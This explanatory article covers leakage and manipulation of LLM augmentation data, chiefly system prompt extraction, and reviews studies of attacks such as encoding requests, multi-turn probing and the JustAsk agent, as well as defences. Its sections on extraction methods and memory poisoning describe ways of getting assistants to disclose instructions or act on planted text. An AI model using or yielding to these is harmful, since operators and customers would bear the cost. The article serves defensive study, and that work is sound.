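# System prompts as augmentation data: leakage and manipulation

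## What augmentation data is and how it reaches the model

Augmentation data is what an AI application adds to the user's own words in a language model's input. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and an application such as a customer-service chatbot is ordinary software built around one. When a customer types a question, the application sends it to the model along with the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the application). The application often adds passages from a document store, and it may add notes that it saved during earlier conversations.

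The term "augmentation data" comes from the AI Exchange, a free reference work on AI security from the non-profit OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project). Rob van der Veer founded the Exchange in 2022. The OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* lists over 170 authors and contributions to the European cybersecurity standard for the AI Act and to two ISO standards. Developers more often say "context" or just "the prompt". A security reference needs a separate term because it treats this data as an asset. An attacker can steal it to see whatever the operator put there, or alter it to change how the application behaves without touching the model.

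### One request, step by step

A hypothetical retailer has a support assistant on its website. The assistant's system prompt contains rules on tone and refunds. The assistant may grant refunds of up to $200 and must pass larger ones to an employee. The retailer's policy documents are in a searchable collection, and the application keeps short notes on customers. A customer writes that she opened a pair of headphones three weeks ago, dislikes the sound and wants to return them.

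The application first loads the system prompt from a file or database. The prompt is the same for every customer. The application has to include it in every request because the model retains nothing between requests. The application also resends anything the assistant seems to remember from earlier requests.

The application next searches a document store for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The OWASP AI Exchange divides RAG into ingestion, indexing, retrieval, augmentation and generation. Ingestion and indexing happen before the customer writes. The application collects the retailer's documents, cuts them into passages and runs each passage through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so software can find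 related texts by comparing the numbers. A vector store is a database that holds the embeddings, usually with the passages.

Retrieval happens while the customer waits. The application embeds her question with the same embedding model and measures how close the result lies to each stored embedding. A common measure is cosine similarity, here for a question embedding *q* and a passage embedding *p*:

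similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score, and a score of 1 means both point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the headphones question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the returns policy has (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage on delivery at (0.96, −0.28) scores 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60. The application keeps the few highest-scoring passages, and augmentation is the step that puts them into the model's input.

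The score measures only closeness of meaning, so a false returns policy that somebody pasted into the company wiki may well score higher than the one from the legal department.

The application then looks up its notes. Agent memory consists of notes that an AI agent (a system that can take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as answer questions) saves in one session and reads back in later ones. Often the model writes the note and the application stores it in a plain text file, a database or a vector store like the one for documents. For this customer, one line from March records that she returned a faulty speaker and preferred store credit. No employee wrote that line, and probably none has checked it.

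Finally the application joins everything and sends it off:

output = model(system prompt + retrieved passages + memory + user message)

The plus signs mean only that the pieces follow one another as text, in an order that varies between applications. Everything inside the brackets is the context. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are part of the function and stay the same from one request to the next. The same context can produce differently worded answers because most applications leave some randomness in the process. Apart from this randomness, if the assistant starts to behave differently and nobody has replaced the model or the code around it, the cause is in the context.

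Three of the four terms are augmentation data, which the customer normally doesn't see. The OWASP AI Exchange calls retrieval a "mostly invisible input channel" for this reason.

An agent repeats the loop several times. If the model requests an order lookup, the application runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the application sends the whole context there, and the provider's systems process it in readable form. Many applications also log the context for debugging. By the time the customer gets her answer, the refund limit may exist in the prompt store, the provider's systems and a log file.

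### Instructions and information in one text

The $200 limit is a rule for the assistant to apply, the returns policy is information, and the customer's message is a request. All three are text in the model's context. Only role markers and training keep them apart, and they may not do so completely.

A role marker is a special symbol that shows where a message begins and whether the operator, the user or the model wrote it. The application supplies labelled messages, and software joins them into one long sequence with markers between them. The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* gives ChatML as an example of such a format for OpenAI's models. Developers train the model on conversations in this kind of format so that it tends to follow text under the operator's marker even when a user asks for something else.

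An application can strip out or disguise anything in a customer's message that resembles a marker, so the customer cannot pass off her text as the operator's. However, the model's response to markers is a learned tendency. Markers enter the same computation as every other symbol, and no software component prevents a sentence in a document from affecting the output as an instruction would. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends neutralising look-alike markers but adds that injections that work through their meaning still get through.

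Databases can enforce a hard boundary between commands and data. In a parameterized query, a program sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it and sends the value for the blank separately. If a customer types a database command into the name field, the database stores it as a name and never runs it. Prompts have no equivalent boundary, and the OWASP AI Exchange names this as the underlying cause of indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content such as a web page or a document.

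The retailer's own documents are full of commands, and the retailer wants the assistant to act on some of them, so training a model to ignore every command outside the system prompt would make it less useful. A returns policy, for example, may include the rule that staff must see a receipt before they accept opened goods. The assistant has to act on some sentences in documents and disregard others, depending on what the operator would want, and no marker in the text shows which are which. Developers make the two kinds even harder to tell apart when they paste retrieved passages into the system message, where the passages take on the operator's marker.

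Security practitioners plan on the assumption that the weakness will stay. The OWASP GenAI Security Project again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of ten risks for applications that use language models. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads' advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because expert votes made up 75% of the score and data from 6,639 incidents, few of them prompt injections, made up the other 25%. The project says there are few because strong defences keep successful attacks out of public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare. Whatever the count, the way the context works means that a document can act as an instruction, though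 this does not show how often one does.

### What the definitions cover

The OWASP AI Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* defines augmentation data in two slightly different ways. In its description of leaks, the term means "ad hoc retrieved information inserted into a prompt, such as system prompts, or documents". In the corresponding protective measure, it means "any data that is inserted into the input of the model", wherever the application stores that data.

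"Ad hoc retrieved" describes the returns policy well, because the application fetched that passage for this question and would have fetched another for a question about delivery. The phrase fits the customer note fairly well. It hardly fits the system prompt, the definition's own first example, because the refund limit goes into every request, whatever the question. Loading a file could count as retrieval, but then "ad hoc" would add nothing to the definition.

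The "any data" definition, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it includes the customer's own message, since the application inserts that too. The OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* avoids this problem in its list of assets that a security programme should protect. The list has separate entries for model input and augmentation data, and augmentation data is what the application inserts *automatically*. On the most workable reading, then, augmentation data is whatever the application adds that the user did not supply with the request. This distinction settles most cases. The result of an order lookup is augmentation data. A PDF that the customer attaches to her message is user input, but the same PDF becomes augmentation data if the application indexes it and later retrieves it for someone else.

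Augmentation data and model input differ more in where the data is than in what kind of data it is. The OWASP AI Exchange reminds anyone assessing a RAG system that retrieved data also counts as input once it is in the prompt. The returns passage is augmentation data while it is in the vector store, and it becomes model input as well when it is sent to the provider in a prompt.

Training data and the model's weights have their own entries in the asset list and differ more sharply from augmentation data. Training data shapes the weights before anyone uses the model, and one document's influence can't easily be removed afterwards. If the retailer had trained a model on last year's returns policy, correcting it would probably require more training. With the policy in a vector store, the retailer can replace the passage, and the next request can use the new one. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that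 once text has been used for training, nobody can enforce the original differences in who may see it. An application that retrieves text can still check who is asking before it fetches a note.

In practice, augmentation data differs from user input mostly in whom it affects. A customer who types a manipulative message into the support chat usually changes only her own conversation. Anyone who alters the system prompt changes every customer's conversation, and a false passage about returns reaches each customer whose question is similar enough to it. The OWASP AI Exchange makes an exception for applications in which users share a context that their messages can influence. Agent memory can create such a shared context if the application does not keep each customer's notes separate.

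### One category or several

A refund limit, a returns policy and a note about a faulty speaker can be grouped together largely because they all reach the model in the same input, and changing any of them can change its answers without retraining. The OWASP AI Exchange accordingly treats manipulation of this data as very similar to data poisoning, the corruption of training data, except that the model's weights do not change. Prompts, indexed passages and notes are all stored in files and databases near the application, and the passages are often copies held outside the archive where the organisation protects the originals. A security team has to find out who can read and who can write to each of them. A team that considers only "the prompt" may fail to check access to the vector store.

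Augmentation data shapes the model's behaviour at the moment of the request, from outside the weights. Effect on behaviour alone would be too broad a definition. Garcia's *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML*, conference slides that give the personal view of a security architect at a bank, counts as data anything that exists as bits and whose content shapes how the model behaves. That includes prompts, retrieved context and vector stores, but also training data and the weights themselves. This breadth helps explain why the slides class 27 of 42 general AI threats as data-security problems.

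The objection to a single category is that its members should carry different authority. The operator gives orders in the system prompt, and a document should inform the answer without overriding them. The assistant should grant refunds of $500 if a manager at the retailer changes the limit in the system prompt from $200 to $500, but should keep to $200 if the higher figure appears only in a passage in the vector store. The term "augmentation data" obscures this difference, as well as differences in who should be able to write each kind of text. Perhaps two people need to edit the system prompt, while dozens contribute to the policy documents, and the model produces the customer notes partly from what strangers type. Secrecy varies just as much. Every customer may read the returns policy, only the customer in the conversation may see the note about them, and the retailer would rather that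 no customer learned the refund limit.

OWASP's other list, the 2026 Top 10, groups the material differently. It turned its old entry on system prompt leakage into "Hidden Context Exposure", which the OWASP AI Exchange's summary says extends to any hidden operational context. That is a step towards one category, but vector and embedding weaknesses keep a separate entry, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows. Help Net Security reports that a different top ten, for agents, covers models with tools and with memory across sessions. The retailer's prompt, document store and customer notes could therefore fall under three headings. Even the OWASP AI Exchange makes a distinction in its advice on defence, where it wants developers to mark off trusted instructions from untrusted data.

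Treating all augmentation data as a single category works better for deciding what to protect, because it includes copies and stores that a narrower category would miss. It doesn't help decide what should count as instructions, so the operator also has to sort the material by who wrote it and who could have changed it.

### Two routes to the data

An attacker can reach augmentation data through the model, using the application's ordinary inputs and outputs, such as a chat message, an answer, or a web page that the application will index. An attacker can also reach it through storage, by breaking into the place where the data is stored or intercepting it between systems.

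The OWASP AI Exchange names two threats to augmentation data, "direct augmentation data leak" and "augmentation data manipulation", and defines each as the result of a conventional attack on data at rest or in transit. It lists two separate threats as other ways for augmentation data to leak: disclosure in output, where the text appears in an answer, and input data leak, where the attacker obtains the finished context, for example on its way to the provider.

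Leakage and manipulation cover more than copying and rewriting text. The OWASP AI Exchange also counts a leak when an attacker reconstructs passages from their embeddings, or when a passage stays retrievable after someone deletes its source document. Manipulation includes forging a passage's date or source, writing directly to the index, and deliberately making retrieval fail so that the application answers without its documents.

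The definition of manipulation sits awkwardly with the example that the OWASP AI Exchange gives for it. Somebody sends a customer-support system a request that contains an invented returns policy. An agent stores a summary in a shared vector store, and other agents then repeat the invented policy to customers until someone finds and removes the entry. Nobody broke into anything. The attacker wrote to support as any customer might, and the application stored the falsehood itself, so a better lock on the database would have made no difference. The harm is the same as after a break-in, but the protection has to sit somewhere else, which is a good reason to record the route along with the threat. For the retailer the combinations look like this, with the terms of the OWASP AI Exchange in brackets:

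| | Through the model | Through storage |
|---|---|---|
| **Leak** | A customer gets the assistant to state the refund limit in an answer (disclosure in output) | An intruder copies the system prompt file or the vector store (direct augmentation data leak) |
| **Manipulation** | A customer's message contains a false returns policy, which the application saves and later retrieves (the example under augmentation data manipulation; indirect prompt injection if the text contains instructions) | An intruder changes $200 to $2,000 in the stored system prompt (augmentation data manipulation) |

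## How system prompts are extracted through a model's answers

A customer who wants to know the retailer's refund limit can ask the assistant what its instructions are instead of breaking into the database where the retailer keeps them. This is the simplest form of prompt extraction, which means recovering a system prompt, word for word or in substance, by querying the application.

A model can repeat its system prompt, just as it can quote a returns policy, because the text is in its context. Developers train models to refuse requests for confidential instructions, and operators often forbid disclosure in the prompt itself, but neither measure removes the text from the context. The model learns to refuse certain kinds of request, and it may still comply when somebody asks for the same text in another way.

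Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, measured how the form of a request affects whether models leak their system prompts. They wrote 80 system prompts for settings such as finance and healthcare, each containing sensitive information such as an API identifier or a confidential policy. They kept the 46 that, by their account, all seven tested models protected against direct questions. They then asked for the instructions as encoded text or in a file format. When the request named one common configuration-file format, GPT-4.1-mini leaked protected content from 96% of the prompts. IBM's Granite 4.0 leaked the least in that format, at 50%. Requests for Morse code succeeded at most 20% of the time.

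Sahu and colleagues think the models process such a request as a formatting task and fail to detect that answering it also discloses the prompt. The results fit that explanation but don't establish what happens inside the models. The rates also include partial leaks, because the judge model counted any fragment or paraphrase. The percentages for three of the seven models are possible only if those models were tested on about 30 prompts each rather than 46. Still, none of these prompts leaked when somebody asked for them directly, so the form of the request clearly made a large difference.

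### Three classes of attack

In direct repetition, the attacker asks for the system prompt in one message, either openly or under a pretext such as translation or formatting. Some attackers add a command meant to cancel the operator's instructions. A successful attack can produce an exact copy of the prompt.

Gradual disclosure spreads the request over several turns. A customer might get the assistant to confirm that it can grant refunds, then that it refers some refund requests to an employee, and later to explain how it decides which ones to refer. Each question looks harmless. The answers stay in the context, so each new disclosure goes only slightly beyond what the assistant has already said.

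Reconstruction from ordinary answers never asks for the prompt at all. The attacker collects normal responses and looks for instructions that would explain them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, treat reconstruction separately from prompt stealing and give a formal version of the attacker's goal. Let *P\** be the real prompt, *P̂* the attacker's guess and *M* the model. The guess should resemble *P\** as closely as possible, and for every test question *x* it should satisfy

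sim(M(P̂, x), M(P\*, x)) > τ

Here sim measures how similar two answers are, and τ is a chosen threshold. Many different prompts can meet this condition, and an instruction that affected none of the collected answers stays hidden. If the retailer's assistant approves a refund of $190 but not one of $210, a customer can estimate the limit without asking for it. Training the model to refuse requests for its prompt doesn't prevent this, because the customer never makes such a request.

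The earliest known extractions required little technique. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) cites reports from February 2023 that simple queries had recovered the instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat. Later that year, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito studied extraction systematically in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. According to Jawad and Brunel's summary, simple text attacks recovered secret prompts from a wide range of models with high precision.

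Researchers then automated the work. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes PLeak (2024), which searches for effective queries on substitute models and then uses them on the real target. Raccoon, a benchmark from the same year, sorts extraction attacks into 14 categories so that researchers can run the same attacks against different models and defences. Another 2024 project, output2prompt, reconstructs the prompt from a model's responses to fixed inputs, according to *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Li, Lin and colleagues also found that long prompts and hidden outputs make extraction harder.

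### JustAsk

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026, revised June 2026) presents JustAsk, which replaces the fixed list of queries with an AI agent that chooses its approach as it goes. The researchers began with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which hands parts of its work to subagents. The main agent disclosed its instructions when they asked. The subagents refused at first, but the main agent got their instructions after the researchers told it to use an extraction strategy. The five recovered prompts totaled 6,973 tokens (words or parts of words).

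For the larger experiment, the agent had 14 single-message techniques and 14 patterns for longer conversations. These stay the same throughout, and the agent learns only which of them to use on a given target. It ranks each technique *s* by a formula known as the upper confidence bound:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has used it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is √2. The square-root term raises the score of techniques the agent has rarely tried. Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. A technique that worked in two of its four tries scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57. A technique that failed in its only try scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent tries the failed technique again. The agent could make up to 20 attempts per model.

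Zheng and colleagues ran the agent on 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and report success on all 41. For 33 of them, a single request that the model reflect on its guidelines was enough. The other eight took longer conversations. Closed models, which outsiders can reach only through their provider, took an average of 4.8 turns, compared with 2.4 for models with downloadable weights and 1.3 for versions that outside developers had adapted.

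### What the 100% measures

"Success" in this experiment means that the agent's results agreed with one another. The agent compares the texts it gets from using the same technique twice, and also compares texts from different techniques. Both comparisons use cosine similarity between embeddings, and their average is the consistency score. A score of at least 0.7 counts as a successful extraction. All 41 models passed, with a lowest score of 0.715. The success rate would be 73.2% with a threshold of 0.80 and 46.3% with 0.85.

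Agreement between answers is decent evidence when a prompt contains something distinctive. If the retailer's assistant gives the same $200 limit under several kinds of questioning, that figure is probably in its context. But a model can also give consistent answers about itself because it learned a standard description in training. Zheng and colleagues illustrate a successful extraction with two such descriptions. In both, the assistant names its developer, lists principles close to "helpful, harmless and honest", and declines harmful or illegal requests. The two descriptions score 0.891, but almost any modern assistant could have produced them.

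Zheng and colleagues graded 68% of the recovered texts as weak, with a basic identity and general guidelines. Another 29% contained specific rules and priorities. Only 2% were verbatim, and these came from one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

It isn't clear that every target had a system prompt. A developer who calls a model through an API (a programming interface) normally writes the system prompt, and if the developer leaves it out, the model may receive none. Providers can add hidden text of their own, and probably did for some of the 41 targets, perhaps including Perplexity's search assistant. However, Zheng and colleagues don't report what the context of their OpenRouter requests contained, or any comparison run with an empty system prompt. Without that comparison, a consistent generic description could have come from a prompt or from training.

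Zheng and colleagues' findings on identity suggest that at least some of the text in the extracted prompts came from training. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and one of them, StepFun's Step3, named three different developers depending on the technique. A company is unlikely to put a competitor's name in its own system prompt. Zheng and colleagues plausibly attribute the wrong names to training on other models' output, but they still count all 11 models as successes.

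The GPT-5.2-codex case is doubtful for a different reason. After 11 turns with the agent, the model filled in a template that the agent had presented as fictional. Zheng and colleagues write that the result mirrors the structure of the actual system prompt, but they did not have that prompt to compare it with.

The paper also reports some of its results inconsistently. In the text, Zheng and colleagues report that 91% of the recovered prompts contain explicit priority statements, and they offer this as support for their method. Their full list of results, however, marks a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41 models. According to a caption to that list, two models have a recorded self-consistency score, but the list includes a score for every model. These may be editing errors, but the headline figure depends on the self-consistency scores.

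The evidence is better where researchers could compare the extracted prompt with another copy. JustAsk's version of the Grok prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the text that xAI had published. For one of Claude Code's subagents, the similarity was 0.94 to a prompt that others had recovered from the installed software. Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the real prompt. This supports using consistency as a guide to accuracy when there is a prompt to find, but it doesn't show whether a given OpenRouter target had one.

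### Tests against known prompts

In a fairer comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave four models the same 1,168-token prompt and allowed each attack three attempts. The text extracted by Raccoon's ready-made queries had an average similarity of about 0.84 to the real prompt, compared with about 0.76 for JustAsk, 0.62 for PLeak and 0.51 for the inversion method behind output2prompt. JustAsk beat Raccoon only on GPT-4o, the most resistant of the four models, by 0.727 to 0.701.

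The adaptive agent, JustAsk, benefited more from extra attempts. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request scored 0.801 after three attempts, ahead of JustAsk at 0.756. After ten attempts, the plain request had not improved, while JustAsk had risen to 0.889. Choosing among techniques therefore helps, but an attacker could achieve most of that score with an ordinary question.

Zheng and colleagues also tested five production assistants, making up to 15 attempts on each. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open source, so their real prompts are available in the code. Cursor's agent, Perplexity Sonar and Copilot CLI are closed, and the researchers don't explain where they got the reference prompts for them. JustAsk's average similarity across the five was 0.703, compared with 0.606 for Raccoon. JustAsk's scores ranged from 0.621 on Cursor to 0.872 on Gemini CLI.

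The average of 0.703 measures how similar the embeddings are, not what share of each prompt leaked. Embeddings capture the general subject of a text, so a vague description of a coding assistant may score fairly high against any coding assistant's prompt. Zheng and colleagues don't report how two unrelated prompts score, which would help in interpreting the average. A good paraphrase of the retailer's prompt that leaves out the refund limit would probably score higher than an answer that contains only "$200".

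Measures of shared wording can give a higher score to a prompt with the opposite meaning than to a paraphrase. Li and colleagues compare a prompt that tells an agent to read a calendar with a version that tells it to refuse. The refusing version scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, while a reworded version with roughly the right meaning scores 27.

The tests with known prompts therefore support a more modest claim than the 100% figure. Deployed assistants disclose much of the substance of their prompts, and some do so for anyone who asks, but exact recovery is less common and how much leaks is hard to measure precisely.

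### Instructions that forbid disclosure

The simplest defence is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tried this on four models with known prompts, and average similarity fell from 0.719 to 0.676. On Claude Opus 4.5 it rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616, but they give no margin of error, so the rise may be due to chance. A warning of about 2,500 characters that lists the known extraction techniques lowered the average to 0.587.

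The remaining scores are hard to interpret. Because every model stayed above 0.5, Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still get substantial information. But they had built the "known" prompts from the mostly generic guidelines recovered in their earlier runs. A model's answer would resemble such a prompt even if it only described the ordinary values the model learned in training. The long warning also takes up space in every request, and the paper doesn't test whether it makes models refuse harmless questions.

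Jawad and Brunel look for better protective wording by automated search. Their method, PSM (prompt sensitivity minimization), leaves the operator's prompt *P* unchanged and adds a short passage *S*, which they call a shield, at the end. The search tries to

minimise L(P + S), subject to U(P + S) ≥ τ

*L* measures how much of the prompt leaks under 50 attack queries, with most weight on the worst leaks. *U* measures how well the assistant still answers ordinary questions compared with the unprotected version, and τ is the lowest acceptable *U*, for example 0.9. A language model proposes five shields, and software tests them. The software then returns up to ten of the best shields with their scores, and the model proposes five new ones. This continues for up to ten rounds. Since the search only needs to send queries and read answers, an operator can use it with a model that runs on a provider's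 servers.

Jawad and Brunel evaluated the shields on three small OpenAI models, using attacks excluded from the search. The table gives the share of Raccoon attacks that succeeded against 30 prompts written in the style of real applications. A judge model counted an attack as successful if the answer contained a paraphrase of the system prompt.

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
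|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| One-line instruction | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Output filter | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Output filter, attacker demands another language | 32% | 48% | 11% |
| PSM | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| PSM, attacker demands another language | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The output filter blocks any answer that repeats five consecutive words of the prompt. A translated prompt rarely contains such a sequence, so the filter loses most of its effect when the attacker asks for a translation. PSM doesn't depend on exact wording and remains much more effective. The one-line instruction also helps more here than the small drop in Zheng and colleagues' average might suggest, at least on GPT-4o-mini. Its value seems to depend a good deal on the model and the attack.

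However, the low figures for PSM exclude partial leaks. The judge gave credit only to answers that preserved the prompt's full meaning, so an answer that revealed only the refund limit would count as a failed attack. Jawad and Brunel also left multi-turn attacks for future work.

On normal questions, the shielded models scored between 99.7% and 114.8% of the unprotected models' results. A value above 100% means that the shielded models' answers were closer to reference answers written by GPT-4o. Overall similarity to a reference is a coarse check, and an average could hide occasional refusals of normal questions, such as a customer's question about refund rules. The search takes a lot of computing, but the resulting shield adds only a little text to each request.

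Sahu and colleagues rewrite the confidentiality instructions to stop the encoded requests described earlier. Before deployment, a reasoning model turns a loose statement such as "this is confidential" into explicit rules. The rules forbid partial disclosure and disclosure in a form that someone could reconstruct, and they take priority over any user request. In the configuration-file format, the average leakage rate across the seven models fell from 75% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 61% to 4%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 96% to 63%. LLaMA-3-8B leaked less in that format but slightly more with three kinds of disguised spelling.

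One weakness of the test is that the same model wrote the new instructions and judged whether they leaked, although people checked a sample of its judgements. Stricter rules may well make an assistant refuse some legitimate formatting requests. Sahu and colleagues can't rule this out because they report no test of ordinary use.

### Defences outside the prompt

Some defences change how the model receives its instructions. ProxyPrompt replaces the prompt with a set of numbers, optimised so that the model behaves as before but an attacker who extracts them gets nothing meaningful. As Zheng and colleagues point out, this requires access to the model's weights and a way to insert the numbers directly. An operator who uses a closed model through an API has neither. SysVec, which encodes instructions as vectors inside the model, has a similar limitation. According to Nayan and colleagues, PromptKeeper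 instead tests statistically whether a response leaks the prompt and, if so, generates a new one with a dummy prompt.

Nayan and colleagues' own system, AdvGuard, examines only the user's queries. A classifier first scores each query and blocks obvious extraction attempts. AdvGuard then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Once a linked group contains 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high. If it is, a neural network uses the pattern of links to classify the group as either an attack or ordinary use, such as revising a document. If the network classifies it as an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

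In tests that mixed attacks with harmless traffic, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack queries. Nayan and colleagues also ran two attacks that adapt to the target's responses against four open models. The full prompt appeared in 74% to 98% of cases without a defence and in 1% to 9% with AdvGuard. One of the four models was GPT-2, released in 2019, and none was a current closed model, so the leakage figures may not apply to the assistants most companies use.

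AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries. At that rate, a retailer with 10,000 ordinary messages a day would have up to 340 false alarms, and some could end a customer's session. The check took 33 milliseconds per query on average, and AdvGuard handled 21.9 queries per second, compared with 35 to 39 for two simpler detectors.

Real attacks may end before AdvGuard's analysis of linked queries begins. That analysis starts at 30 related queries, but JustAsk needed fewer than five turns on average even for closed models. Against such a short attack, AdvGuard would have to rely mainly on its single-query classifier. The classifier detected at least 95% of the queries from several collections of known attacks, but only 69% on its own in a different test that included ordinary conversations. Nayan and colleagues didn't test JustAsk, and they exclude attackers who spread their queries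 over several accounts. Reconstruction from ordinary answers would probably be even harder to detect, because every query could be one that a real customer might send.

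## What a leaked system prompt gives an attacker

Suppose a customer has extracted the support assistant's entire system prompt. The assistant works as before, and no other customer notices anything. How much the leak harms the retailer depends on what the prompt contains and what the software around the model lets the customer do with it.

### What each part of a prompt reveals

A password or an API key (a code that gives a program access to a service) is the most dangerous thing to leave in a prompt, because an attacker can use it without the assistant. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its 2025 top ten, describes a prompt containing the login details for one of the model's tools, which an attacker extracts and uses for her own purposes. SecureFlag, a security-training company, notes in its guide *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* that the key may also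 be in a tool's description.

An agent's prompt often lists the tools it can call and the format of each call. The retailer's might include a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount. SecureFlag describes an attacker who obtains only such a list. Even without a password, she now knows which tool to target and what a valid call looks like. OWASP points out that knowing the type of database can also be useful, because she can then choose hostile commands that suit it.

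An attacker who knows the prompt's thresholds and exceptions knows which claims to make. If the prompt lets the assistant exceed a $200 refund limit for goods that arrived damaged, a dishonest customer will report damage. OWASP describes a bank whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day and a customer's loans to $10,000, and concludes that attackers who learn these limits can exceed them. That follows only if the bank relies on the model to enforce the limits, because knowing them doesn't help an attacker if the bank's payment software rejects larger amounts.

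An attacker can also exploit internal roles described in a leaked prompt. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, the prompt tells the model to send customers with a certain tier code to a premium service, and an attacker who has read the code uses it to pose as one of them. This works only if the application accepts a code typed into the chat without checking the customer's account.

An attacker who has read the filtering rules knows what to avoid. For example, a prompt might tell the model to answer any request for another customer's details with a fixed refusal. The attacker can then recognise that refusal and try a request that the rule doesn't quite cover. A ban can also reveal something the system is able to do. In another OWASP scenario, the prompt forbids offensive content, external links and running code. The attacker reads the list, uses prompt injection to get around it and runs code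 on the operator's system. Without the leak, she might not have known to try running code.

Finally, a competitor may want the wording itself. Li and colleagues call the system prompt key intellectual property and argue that extracting it lets a rival reproduce a service at almost no cost. Their claim is probably too strong for the retailer, whose assistant also depends on its policy documents, customer notes and order system. It is more accurate for a small company whose product is little more than a carefully written prompt on top of another company's model.

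An attacker can collect much of this without seeing the full text. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) draws on research by the security company Akamai into more than 170 real assistants. Meiri reports that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal its tools, limits and sources of knowledge, which an attacker can use to tailor the next attempt. He doesn't say how many of the assistants did this, and Akamai is about to offer a detector for such probing, so the claim needs some caution. The claim does fit the extraction results, in which partial disclosure was much more common than an exact copy.

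### The same leak in three versions

In the first version of the retailer's prompt, a developer has included the database password so that the assistant can look up orders. The customer who extracts the prompt can try to log in to the database with her own software. If the database accepts outside connections, she can read whatever that account can read, perhaps the name and address of every customer. If the account can also write, she can change orders. The assistant's instructions don't restrict her because she is no longer using the assistant. The retailer has to change the password and find out what she copied.

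The second version contains no password. It tells the assistant to grant refunds of up to $200, with an exception for damaged goods, and nothing else enforces the limit, because the refund tool pays whatever amount the model enters. A customer who reads the leaked prompt learns that she should claim her $900 laptop is damaged, and if the model accepts the claim, she gets $900. The leak made her attempt easier, but it didn't create the weakness. A persistent customer who had never seen the prompt might have talked the assistant into the same refund, and hiding the prompt better wouldn't stop the tool from paying it.

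The third version has the same wording as the second, but the refund software rejects any amount over $200 unless an employee has approved it in a separate system. Even if a customer tricks the model into requesting a $900 refund, the software will reject it without that approval.

She has still learned that she can submit a false claim for $195 and expect the assistant to settle it without an employee. The check in code limits the size of each refund, so twenty such claims would cost the retailer $3,900 unless the software also counts refunds per customer.

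The second and third customers hold identical text, so a security team has to check the refund software as well as the leaked prompt to tell how serious the leak is. OWASP's 2026 edition allows for this with a severity scale that runs from informational to critical, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing. SecureFlag puts a prompt with no secrets and no security-relevant logic at the bottom of the scale. It puts prompts that contain credentials at the top, along with applications that depend on the prompt's secrecy to decide who may do what.

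These cases illustrate how harm could follow, but they are not reported incidents. Measuring the harm requires an experiment in which someone extracts a prompt and then tries to use it.

### ExtraHerO and its three measures

Li and colleagues ran such an experiment with their own extraction attack, ExtraHerO (Extraction with Hierarchical Optimization). The attack starts from an outline of a typical system prompt, with parts for the role, workflow, tools, output format and any constraints. A language model writes queries to fill in each part, and a second model compares the answers with the outline and notes what is missing. An evaluator ends the search when the answers add little new text. It restarts the search if the answers keep adding new text but the list of gaps hardly changes, because the target is then probably making up text.

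The researchers tested chatbots with 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity:

| Level | What the prompt contains | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A persona | 100 tokens |
| 2 | A persona, plus an output format or tools | 250 tokens |
| 3 | All of these, plus multi-step reasoning | 500 tokens |
| 4 | Level 3, plus defences against extraction | 600 tokens |
| 5 | Real prompts from commercial services | 4,000 tokens or more |

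GPT-4o wrote the artificial prompts and was also the model under attack. Many of the real ones came from public collections of leaked prompts.

Li and colleagues use three measures. With *P\** again as the real prompt and *P̂* as the extracted one, they are:

fidelity = sim(P\*, P̂)

functionality = sim(M(P\*, x), M(P̂, x))

adversarial utility = ASR(with P̂) − ASR(without P̂)

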